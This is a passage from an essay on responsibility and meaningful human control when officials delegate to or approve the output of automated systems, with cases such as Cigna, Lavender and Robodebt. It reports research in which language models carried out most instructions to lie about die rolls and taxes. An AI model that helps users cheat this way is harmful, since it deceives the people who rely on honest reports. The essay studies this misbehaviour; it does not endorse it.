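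The experiments don't suggest that distance makes people unable to recognise a reason to stop. If it did, it would remove their responsibility. Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they went on shocking a man in another room. They recognised the reason to stop but didn't act on it. Distance seems to have made it easier for them to carry on, as a crowd makes it easier to throw a stone, but we don't excuse people who throw stones in crowds.

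Responsibility is harder to assign when distance makes decisions more severe. The evidence that it does is mixed, since remote hearings were associated with harsher results in Illinois and Arkansas but not, on the whole, in California. If the television system was the reason Chicago's judges set higher bail, each judge was responsible for the amounts she set, but none could have seen the pattern in her own cases, because it showed up only across hundreds of thousands of them.

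The officials who ran the system were better placed to find the effect. They introduced video hearings without any research into their effects and kept them for nine years, although defence lawyers complained that the court was a "cattle call". On 11 December 2008, Diamond and colleagues gave their first results to the lawyers in a lawsuit against the county. Four days later the court dismissed the case because the county had gone back to live hearings.

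## Does a person who delegates to a machine, or approves its output, still decide?

The judges in Cook County saw little of the defendants on their screens, but they set the bail themselves. Officials who use decision-making software often do less. Some tell a machine what they want and leave the rest to it, while others look at its recommendation and click to approve it. Both processes include a person, but it isn't obvious that she has decided anything.

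### Cheating through a machine

A person who delegates still chooses what to tell the machine, and how she has to give those instructions affects how honest she is. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had Americans watch ten die rolls and report the numbers. Participants earned from one cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6, so they could make money by lying. In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves, while three others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

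| Who reported | What participants did | Honest (about) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what it should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of example reports | 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

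In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at nearly the same rates.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that she is lying, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets her ask only for money and leave the details of the lying to the program. The dial result may overstate the cheating, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who left it near the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and nobody knows whether people would use a dial in the same way to take thousands of dollars.

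The people who turned the dial still decided to cheat, or at least to risk it. When a separate group saw the example reports, most correctly predicted how a program trained on them would behave. A participant who picked the fully dishonest examples therefore had little excuse for being surprised when the program lied for her, even though she never stated the lie herself.

In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. They asked the model to cheat about as often as they asked the person. In a version about paying tax, they wanted the model to declare 83 per cent of their income and the person 85 per cent. But people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the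 die game and about 60 per cent in the tax game.

General reminders about honesty did little to stop most of the models. A line forbidding false reports, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may comply more or less often.

If a manager tells a clerk to stop Ruth Hallam's benefit on a pretext, the clerk may refuse, and if he obeys, he shares the blame. If the manager gives the same instruction to a compliant model, no one else has a chance to refuse, so it is clearer that the manager made the decision.

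Some people seem to delegate in order to avoid feeling this. In the experiment *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and those who involved an AI gave away less. Generous people were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they would have felt worse about keeping the money openly. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it, though they may have blamed it because they had used it. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis named the user first among those responsible when a machine cheats, especially if the user knowingly or subtly encouraged it.

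### The feeling of having done it

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's acts and, through them, events. Researchers can ask people about it directly, but people who have done harm have a reason to say they felt little control, so many researchers measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and guesses how long the gap was. In many experiments, people have judged the gap to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and take a shorter guess as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

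Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with 13 people in a flight simulator. When another aircraft appeared in their path, they had to change course. The researchers varied how much the autopilot did:

1. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The autopilot chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
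3. The autopilot chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The autopilot did everything, and the participant watched.

Participants judged the gap before the result to be longer with each step, and said they had done less to cause the manoeuvre. They pressed the same button in the first three versions, but pressing it felt less like acting when the autopilot had already chosen the heading. An official who clicks "approve" is in much the same position as the participants in the third version.

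Orders have a similar effect. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) paid volunteers to take money from a partner or give her a painful electric shock, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. The volunteers judged the gap between pressing a key and hearing a tone to be 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 under orders. In a second experiment, volunteers rated their responsibility at 87 per cent when free and 35 per cent under orders. The volunteers took turns as victim, which might have made harming each other feel like part of a game, but *Obedience induces agentic shifts* reports the same effect on judged time when the roles stayed fixed.

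The person giving an order doesn't simply gain the feeling that the person obeying it loses. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) put women in groups of three, as commander, agent and victim. Agents judged the gap to be longer when they were obeying. Commanders judged it to be about as long when they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) as when they watched an agent choose freely (475). Yet the same women rated their responsibility as commanders at 82 per cent, so they knew that the shocks were their doing, even if giving the order felt, by this measure, no different from watching.

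In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), people rated their responsibility at 86 per cent when they ordered a robot to give shocks and 76 per cent when they ordered a human to, presumably because they couldn't share the blame with a robot. The figure was 56 per cent when they only passed on the experimenter's orders. These participants ordered each shock separately, so they were more like the people who wrote rules in the die game than those who turned a dial. Those who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks when they had the choice.

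Thirteen of the 48 people in this study said they had sometimes disobeyed the experimenter, ten of them to spare the victim. So the others could have refused too, even though passing on an order felt less like a decision.

The judged gap may not measure agency. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) found that people judged the gap to be no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones that were just as predictable. They attribute the usual effect to prediction and to how the brain combines sensory signals. If they are right, the evidence about automation and orders rests mainly on self-reports, which the indirect measure was supposed to replace.

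### Choosing from what the machine leaves

Some systems let a person choose but first remove options that the software classifies as unsafe. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people who supervise a delivery drone. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos of flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each video, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, the system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest.

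In each of the first nine flights, the system left a correct action available, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. In an earlier experiment, described in the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people's sense of agency instead weakened step by step as they had fewer alternatives. The single-option group, which had nothing to choose between, also made the best decisions in the first nine flights. Cutting the options to four or two brought no detectable improvement. Although people with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer more responsible.

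Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove bad options without weakening responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, but people who had several buttons felt more responsible for the crash than people who had one, so the mere appearance of choice made people feel more responsible. A firm could exploit this by giving its supervisors two useless buttons instead of one. Faas and colleagues recognize this danger and say that such pseudo-choices should not count as oversight.

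Participants could also have rejected every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. This was sensible, because doing nothing could not have saved the drone. By contrast, many people who approve recommendations in offices can prevent a loss by refusing. If they reject a recommendation to stop someone's benefit, that person keeps it.

### Automation bias

People who could reject a machine's output often approve it even when it is wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking is called automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly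 and the most experienced 46 per cent.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2025. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. There was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the course helped, but it clearly didn't remove the problem.

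Soldiers' decisions about attacks can shift in the same way. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), military cadets acted as drone operators, weighing the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. They worked alone, with an AI that tended to recommend attacking, or with one that tended to recommend restraint. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible when working with an AI. But their estimates of time gaps suggested a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases, which is another reason to be careful with that measure.

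If a machine is usually right, a sensible person will often defer to it, and checking may do more harm than good. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in tasks where the AI was better than the person. So as machines improve, an approver who uses her own judgement may make the results less accurate, while one who always defers will not improve them. An institution that keeps an approver for accuracy therefore needs evidence that she catches the machine's errors. If it keeps her because people are owed a human decision, she needs to consider each case, even if she nearly always agrees with the machine.

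### Oversight that people cannot provide

Governments often allow officials to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), and argued that they can make matters worse:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, correct its biases and make exceptions to it.
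2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do these things reliably.
3. A promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public and the agencies that use the algorithm.
4. When the algorithm does harm, the vendor and the policymakers can point to the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.
5. Therefore a requirement of oversight can make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and harder for anyone to hold the people behind them to account.

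A poor check is better than none if the office would have used the system anyway. If one official in five would have noticed the letter from Hallam's employer, then one claimant in five would have kept her rent money. But Green worries that the office might not have used the system without the check. A minister who could not say "an official reviews every case" might have had to test the software properly or give up the idea. Whether oversight rules do harm therefore depends on what governments would have done without them, which experiments on automation bias can't show.

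Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before it starts using the algorithm. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system instead of the person who reviews its output.

### Where the human sits in the loop

Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" if a person takes part in its operation, but that part can vary widely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to define three arrangements. It treats the software as a machine that can pause and consult an outside source, called an oracle, which in this case is a person. A consultation is a *real query* if the person's answer can change which results the machine may still produce, not counting her power to halt it.

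- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can only stop the machine or let it continue.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. Theorists call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* the machine may consult the person many times and use each answer in its further work. This is a Turing reduction.

A driver using a route planner is monitoring trivially if she accepts or rejects the one route it offers. She is taking an endpoint action if she picks from several routes, and interacting if she works out the times, stops and priorities with the planner.

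The official who approves or rejects a recommendation to stop Hallam's benefit is a trivial monitor by this definition. But "trivial" describes her effect on the computation. Her decision is still among the most important in the office, because Hallam keeps her home if the official rejects the recommendation. Chiodo and colleagues accept that a person who can only halt a machine may be crucial to keeping it safe.

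They prefer involved interaction where it is possible, because the person learns something from each query about how the machine is reaching its result. But after a long exchange, investigators may find it hard to tell whose contribution caused an error, whereas a single approval at the end is easy to find. A responsible person may therefore be easiest to name when she understood least about how the machine reached its result.

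Any of these arrangements can fail. Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes into five groups: the machine itself, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws or unreasonable expectations. Their main example is a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
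|---|---|
| 6 | The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her |
| 1.5 | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The car warned the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The software had no category for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crossing. For 19 minutes, the operator's only task had been to hold her hands near the wheel without touching it. The warning gave her about as much time as a person needs to react. American investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. The failures therefore came from all five groups.

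### Taking the blame for the machine

Prosecutors charged the operator and decided that Uber was not criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person takes the blame for a system she had little control over, and so protects the system and the company that built it.

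One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, with less attention to the decades of automation that had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

A person in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. If the Uber operator was watching her phone, she neglected her one task and deserves some blame. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and the company relied on her to do it for hours. Blaming her is unjust to the extent that it holds her responsible for the company's choices as well as her own.

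The same point counts against appointing an approver so that someone will be responsible. An institution can make her *liable* by putting her name on a form, but it can't make her blameworthy for an error she had no chance to notice.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

In two reported cases, we can estimate how much time approvers had. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compared each procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses that the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, Cigna sent the claim to one of its doctors to deny. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files,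 and a former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about twelve doctors. One doctor denied some 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so it could expect most of its mistakes to go unchallenged.

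Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for checking codes on common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster. It added that the review took place after treatment and so never denied anyone care, and that people could resubmit a claim or appeal.

These points are a reasonable defence of automation. If checking the codes requires no medical judgement, software can do it, and a patient loses little if no doctor considers her case. But then the doctor's signature serves no medical purpose. If the denials did require medical judgement, nobody could have exercised it in 1.2 seconds. Either way, the doctors did not decide the individual claims. The people who wrote the list of accepted diagnoses had decided them in advance, much as the committee had decided Hallam's.

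The doctors knew they weren't reading the files and signed the denials anyway, so they weren't in a moral crumple zone either, at least not in the way the Uber operator was. They may not be to blame for a particular error in the codes, but they can be blamed for letting patients believe that a doctor had read their files.

Members of Congress demanded information from Cigna in 2023, and patients sued. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the patients' case continue. The patients rely on the wording of their insurance plans, which said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. At an investor day in September 2026, Cigna's executives said they would automate and modernise the company's processes (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*).

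### Lavender: twenty seconds per person

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and approved its use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

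At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. The check the officer described could have caught very few of them, because it would reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake but not that it had confused a man with a fighter of the same name.

The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can have a rule that its officers ignore under pressure. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by the reports, and Human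 Rights Watch argued in September 2024 that such tools risked leading Israeli forces to break the laws of war. The army keeps secret the records that would show how long officers spent reviewing targets and what they looked at.

If the army's account is right, the analysts made the decisions and Lavender helped them find information. If the officers' account is right, those who authorised the strikes still did something serious, because they let a person's name through knowing that one in ten was wrong and that they had not checked for the usual errors. The commanders who approved the procedure also knew the error rate and accepted it for the whole list. Himmelreich's view of control over a risk would make them answerable for that even if no one could say which names were wrong.

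### Robodebt: nobody checking

Australia's government removed the human check on welfare debts. Its welfare agency had long compared benefit records with tax records, and when they disagreed, an officer would investigate, sometimes by asking an employer for payslips. Under a scheme that began in 2015, later known as Robodebt, software took over this work. It demanded that people explain the difference. If they didn't, or couldn't find payslips that were years old, it divided their annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

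Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job, went on benefits and correctly reported no income for the other half. The software would spread his $26,000 evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. It would then treat him as having hidden $1,000 in each fortnight he was on benefits, and bill him for payments he had been entitled to. Any officer who looked at his payslips would have seen the mistake. The agency had been following up roughly 20,000 cases a year, but at its peak the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

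The government defended the scheme for more than three years. In November 2019 it stopped relying on averaged income and accepted that debts calculated that way were unlawful. It had wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from over 400,000 people. A court approved a settlement in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

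No caseworker could take the blame for the debts, because none had approved them. A royal commission reported in 2023 on the ministers and senior officials who had set up and continued the scheme, some of whom said they had believed it was lawful. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had broken the service's code of conduct. In 2025, Australia's anti-corruption commission, which had at first declined to act, decided to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it.

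Robodebt supports Green in one way, because investigators had no approver to blame and so turned to the people who had chosen the system. But this took a royal commission, and until then hundreds of thousands of people had no one who would read their payslips. Officers would have prevented much of the harm if they had five minutes for each case, but with 1.2 seconds they would have prevented none of it and might have been blamed for it.

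### What an approver needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a person oversees an AI effectively only if she understands the system well enough, can act on her own judgement, has the power to intervene, and intends to do what the oversight is for. Chiodo and colleagues build on these conditions, which are about preventing harm. For an approver to count as having decided a case, she needs something similar:

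1. She needs time to consider it. A clear case may take a minute, but no one can weigh a medical file in the time it takes to click.
2. She needs information about the person, beyond the machine's recommendation, and some idea of where the machine tends to go wrong. The officer who checked only whether a target was a man lacked both.
3. She needs to be competent to recognise an error when she sees one. The radiologists' results suggest that this takes years of practice, and even then it often fails.
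4. She needs a real power to refuse. Her refusal must change what happens, and she must be able to refuse without her manager punishing her for falling behind.

These conditions come in degrees, and the fourth is easy to misjudge from outside. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve files without really checking them, or that the software rarely makes mistakes. An office could learn more by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its officials catch.

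The official who approved the recommendation about Hallam in ten seconds had the power to refuse it, and we can assume she knew the rules on back wages. But she did not have time to find the employer's letter, and the screen did not show it, so she did not judge that Hallam's payment was regular income. She did decide to let the recommendation through unread, and she has to answer for that if she could have opened the file.

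Whether the official could have read Hallam's letter depends on her workload. If she spends ten seconds on each file, she can approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If her manager set that number as her target, he decided that nobody would read the letter, even though he had never heard of Hallam.

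## What would make human control meaningful?

An official who approves 2,880 files a day takes part in every decision but controls hardly any of them. Armies face the same problem with a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him. In 2013 Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, urged the British government to make "meaningful human control over individual attacks" the central aim of any rules on autonomous weapons (Wood, *Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026). By 2014, according to Liu and Xu, the phrase had become a central theme of United Nations talks.

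The words "over individual attacks" make this a demand for presence, since someone has to attend to each attack as it happens. Wood calls this version of the principle a disguised ban and objects that it would rule out weapons few people oppose, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for anyone's approval. It could even rule out shells that split into several warheads, because nobody aims each one.

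Five years after Moyes coined the phrase, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. The theory they offered in 2018 doesn't require a person at each attack.

### Tracking and tracing

Their starting point was guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's idea that a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains how each half of this idea became a condition on systems that make decisions:

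- **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- **Tracing.** At least one person must be able to understand what the system can do and, at the same time, appreciate her own moral responsibility for how it behaves.

According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. To meet this test, a welfare office checking a large payment must count it as monthly income if it is a month's regular wages, but not if it is back wages. The rule that stopped Ruth Hallam's benefit meets the first condition and fails the second, because it depends only on the amount. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" mean that the office must also be able to show, for instance by testing the system on old files, that it responds in this way and hasn't just produced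 the right results by luck.

Tracing adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory more loosely. They required ownership in order to excuse people whose decisions come from drugs, manipulation or brainwashing. A person's deliberation is normally her own even if she knows nothing about how her brain works. A machine's processing isn't anyone's own in this way, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replaced ownership with a person's understanding of the machine.

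Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Tracking concerns how a system would behave across a range of cases, and a designer can determine that months in advance. Tracing requires a person in the system's design or use, but that person could be asleep when the system acts. The theory also counts the people, rules and institutions around a machine as parts of the system. A caseworker who reads every letter may be what makes a welfare office track the right reasons, but software could do the same job.

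### The conditions in the welfare office

All five arrangements for deciding Hallam's case produced the same mistake, but one mistake doesn't show that a system fails to track reasons, since people who respond well to reasons still make mistakes. The test is whether a letter like the one from Hallam's employer would usually have changed the result.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
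| An official across the desk | Passes if she usually acts on such letters | Passes if she knows how the office records income and accepts the decision as hers |
| The same official by video | The same, if she gets the documents | The same |
| An official who reads only the file | The same | The same |
| An official who approves in ten seconds | Fails, unless the software reads letters | She probably fails, though whoever set up the process might pass |
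| A system acting alone | Fails under the committee's rule | Fails if nobody learned what the income field could contain |

The process can fail both conditions even when an official sits across the desk from Hallam. Suppose he listens to her politely, then stops the payment because of an instruction on his screen. He would have stopped it whatever her letter said, so the process fails the tracking condition. He doesn't know that the income field can contain a lump sum, and he thinks of the decision as the computer's. If nobody else in the office knows better, the process also fails the tracing condition.

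A designer might have meaningful control over a decision even if she is absent when it is made. Suppose she replaces the committee's rule with software that reads every document in a file and leaves the benefit unchanged if a letter explains a large payment. She tests it on thousands of old cases, learns that it sometimes misreads poor scans, has the office check those by hand, and accepts that she must answer for what it does. Then somebody scans a letter in Hallam's file badly, and the software fails to detect the problem. Nobody looks at her case, and she loses two months' rent even though the system was under meaningful human control. Hallam would have a better claim to an explanation than under the committee's rule, because someone could give her one, but this kind of control does not guarantee her the right decision.

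### Near and distant reasons

A system can respond perfectly to what its user wants right now and still go against what she cares about. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore arranged reasons by their distance from the action. The most *proximal* reasons are immediate intentions, such as braking now. Plans, such as getting home safely, are more *distal*, and general values and social norms are the most distal.

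They also suggested a simple rule for a self-driving car, which Kozlovski quotes. If we number the reasons *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, from the most proximal to the most distal, the rule is:

*Act on the lowest-numbered reason that does not conflict with any higher-numbered one.*

In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive the car herself. Her wish doesn't conflict with any more distal reason, so the car lets her. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction, and Lucy isn't slowing down. Her wish to drive then conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes back control.

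In the welfare office, the most proximal reason might be an official's wish to clear one more file before lunch. A program that gets files approved in ten seconds serves that wish very well. More distant reasons, in order, are the office's plan to recover overpayments this year, the rule that only regular income counts, and the purpose of the benefit, which is to keep people like Hallam fed and housed.

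More general reasons aren't always weightier. Most people would let a badly bleeding passenger's immediate need to reach a hospital override the general norm of keeping to the speed limit. Saving public money and keeping people housed are about equally general values, so we can't choose between them by asking which is more general. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave it to public debate which of these general, or "distal", reasons a system should track.

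### Whose reasons should count?

Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that meaningful human control requires a system to track *normative* reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than *motivating* reasons, which are whatever its users happen to act on. Suppose ministers want to cut the welfare bill, and the office adjusts its software to stop any payment that looks doubtful. The software would then track the ministers' motivating reasons very closely, but on Veluwenkamp's view that isn't enough.

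Kozlovski thinks this would sometimes make machines too strict. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. It does seem right for the car to refuse if he tells it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Some researchers therefore want designers to specify in advance which moral questions a system should consider. A car might have to consider where it is safe to drive, but not why its passenger wants to make the trip.

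Veluwenkamp also points out that everyone may have a reason to prevent hardship, so a system that tracks this reason isn't thereby under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues answer that many of people's reasons come from their roles. A welfare official has a special reason to prevent wrongful stops because that is part of her job. This helps identify who must answer for the system, but it gives a lot of power to whoever defines the roles. If ministers decide that an official's job is to save money, Hallam's reasons will count only if someone else's role includes protecting her.

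### Reasons nobody can rank

Even if everyone agreed about which reasons count, the reasons might not settle what to do, as Tasioulas pointed out about bail decisions. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better for her, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, as if she might as well toss a coin. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and thinks it is common. An officer dealing with mutinous soldiers has to weigh justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation. We could program a computer to score each of these and add up the scores, but there is no unit in which to measure them, so the total would be arbitrary.

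This is a problem for tracking, because a system can't follow the balance of reasons where there isn't one. It is also a problem for tracing. If a program recommends giving a donated organ to patient A, a doctor can truthfully say that A is younger. But patient B may have other things in her favour, so A's youth doesn't explain why the program recommended A over B.

Philosophers have suggested two ways to choose in such cases. Some think the standard of comparison is vague, and that people can choose by picking a more precise version of it. Ruth Chang thinks the options are "on a par", and that a person can make one of them the better choice for herself by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves open how either idea would work in a machine. Picking a precise standard seems easier to do in advance, and a hospital could publish the one it picked. Chang's commitments are harder to delegate, since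 they are supposed to express who the chooser is.

The difficulty doesn't defeat the theory. A human doctor can't show that A was the better choice either, and nobody concludes that she lacks control over her decision. A system could track reasons well enough by never choosing an option that the reasons rule out, as long as some person has to answer for how it chooses among the rest. Hallam's case doesn't raise this difficulty, because the letter showed that she was entitled to her money. A better example would be a case where the office has overpaid someone in debt and must decide how much to recover.

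### How much must anyone understand?

Kozlovski observes that the theory is deliberately vague about what it means to understand a system. Knowing how it usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need an expert's knowledge of how it works inside. In Kozlovski's example, a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, because a program advises him to. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, so Herbert has good reason to trust it. It doesn't explain its advice, so he can't say why it advised rejecting April. He didn't know he was discriminating, and the rejection reveals no prejudice of his. He is little more than a messenger. The company couldn't satisfy tracing by declaring him responsible, just as Uber couldn't have satisfied it by putting an untrained person behind the wheel.

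One remedy is to have the program explain its decisions, though a decision that combines thousands of small factors may not reduce to a short list of reasons, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its answer. Santoni de Sio thinks such explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for tracing.

Knowing where a system fails is often more useful than knowing how it works. Commanders need to know how far a rifle shoots accurately, but they don't study the physics of bullets. If Herbert had known how often the program rejected Black women with the same qualifications as successful applicants, he could have distrusted its advice about April without understanding its code. By this standard, a person understands a system well enough when she can tell which kinds of cases it is likely to get wrong. This is hard with new systems, because nobody has yet seen most of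 their mistakes.

### Speed and the logic of targeting

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people can control such systems in a morally adequate way, even when a human is part of the process. In her view, soldiers who work with these systems become parts of them rather than users of a passive tool, and the systems influence what the soldiers notice and what they count as a reason.

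One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, an American army programme meant to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software shows a crew member a list of "objects of interest", and the army stresses that the software can't fire. Schwarz replies that people who have to decide quickly rely on automatic thinking, which fills gaps with a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. The software may also sort objects by irrelevant features. Researchers found that a program trained to tell wolves from dogs was using the background, because the photographs of wolves tended to have snow in them.

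Schwarz also relies on Fischer and Ravizza. She takes them to require that a person see herself as a moral agent, know enough, and own the process by which she decides, free from undue influence. A defender of tracking and tracing could therefore agree with much of what Schwarz writes about hurried crews and conclude that those crews fail the tracing condition.

Her point about influence is harder to answer. Suppose an officer has worked with a targeting program for so long that he regards a score of 80 as a reason to strike. The program then responds perfectly to his reasons, because he acquired them by using it. If tracking meant responding to whatever motivates the people in charge, this would count as control. Veluwenkamp's version avoids that result, since a high score is a good reason to kill someone only if it is good evidence about him. But someone still has to be able to judge whether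 it is, and an officer whose reasons came from using the program may no longer be the right person to do so.

### Control before launch

Wood draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same weaknesses. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody supervises or can call back, as long as they set its limits well before they launch it. They can do this in several ways:

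- They can choose the hardware. A drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away.
- They can restrict where and when it operates.
- They can specify what counts as a target and how many sensors must agree before it attacks.

Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are asleep. If she sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and it does, Wood would say it has extended her will. If it hits a bulldozer she knew might be there, it was still under her control, just as a grenade is under the control of a soldier who throws it into a building that may contain civilians.

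Wood contrasts such weapons with systems that recommend targets to people. A commander using such a weapon has to think about the whole attack beforehand, whereas an analyst who sees the machine's recommendation first may simply defer to it, which Wood calls "will-offloading". So a weapon with no human in the loop can be under better control than a strike that a human approves. Wood and Schwarz largely agree on this, because Schwarz's evidence about haste and deference is strongest against approval at the last moment.

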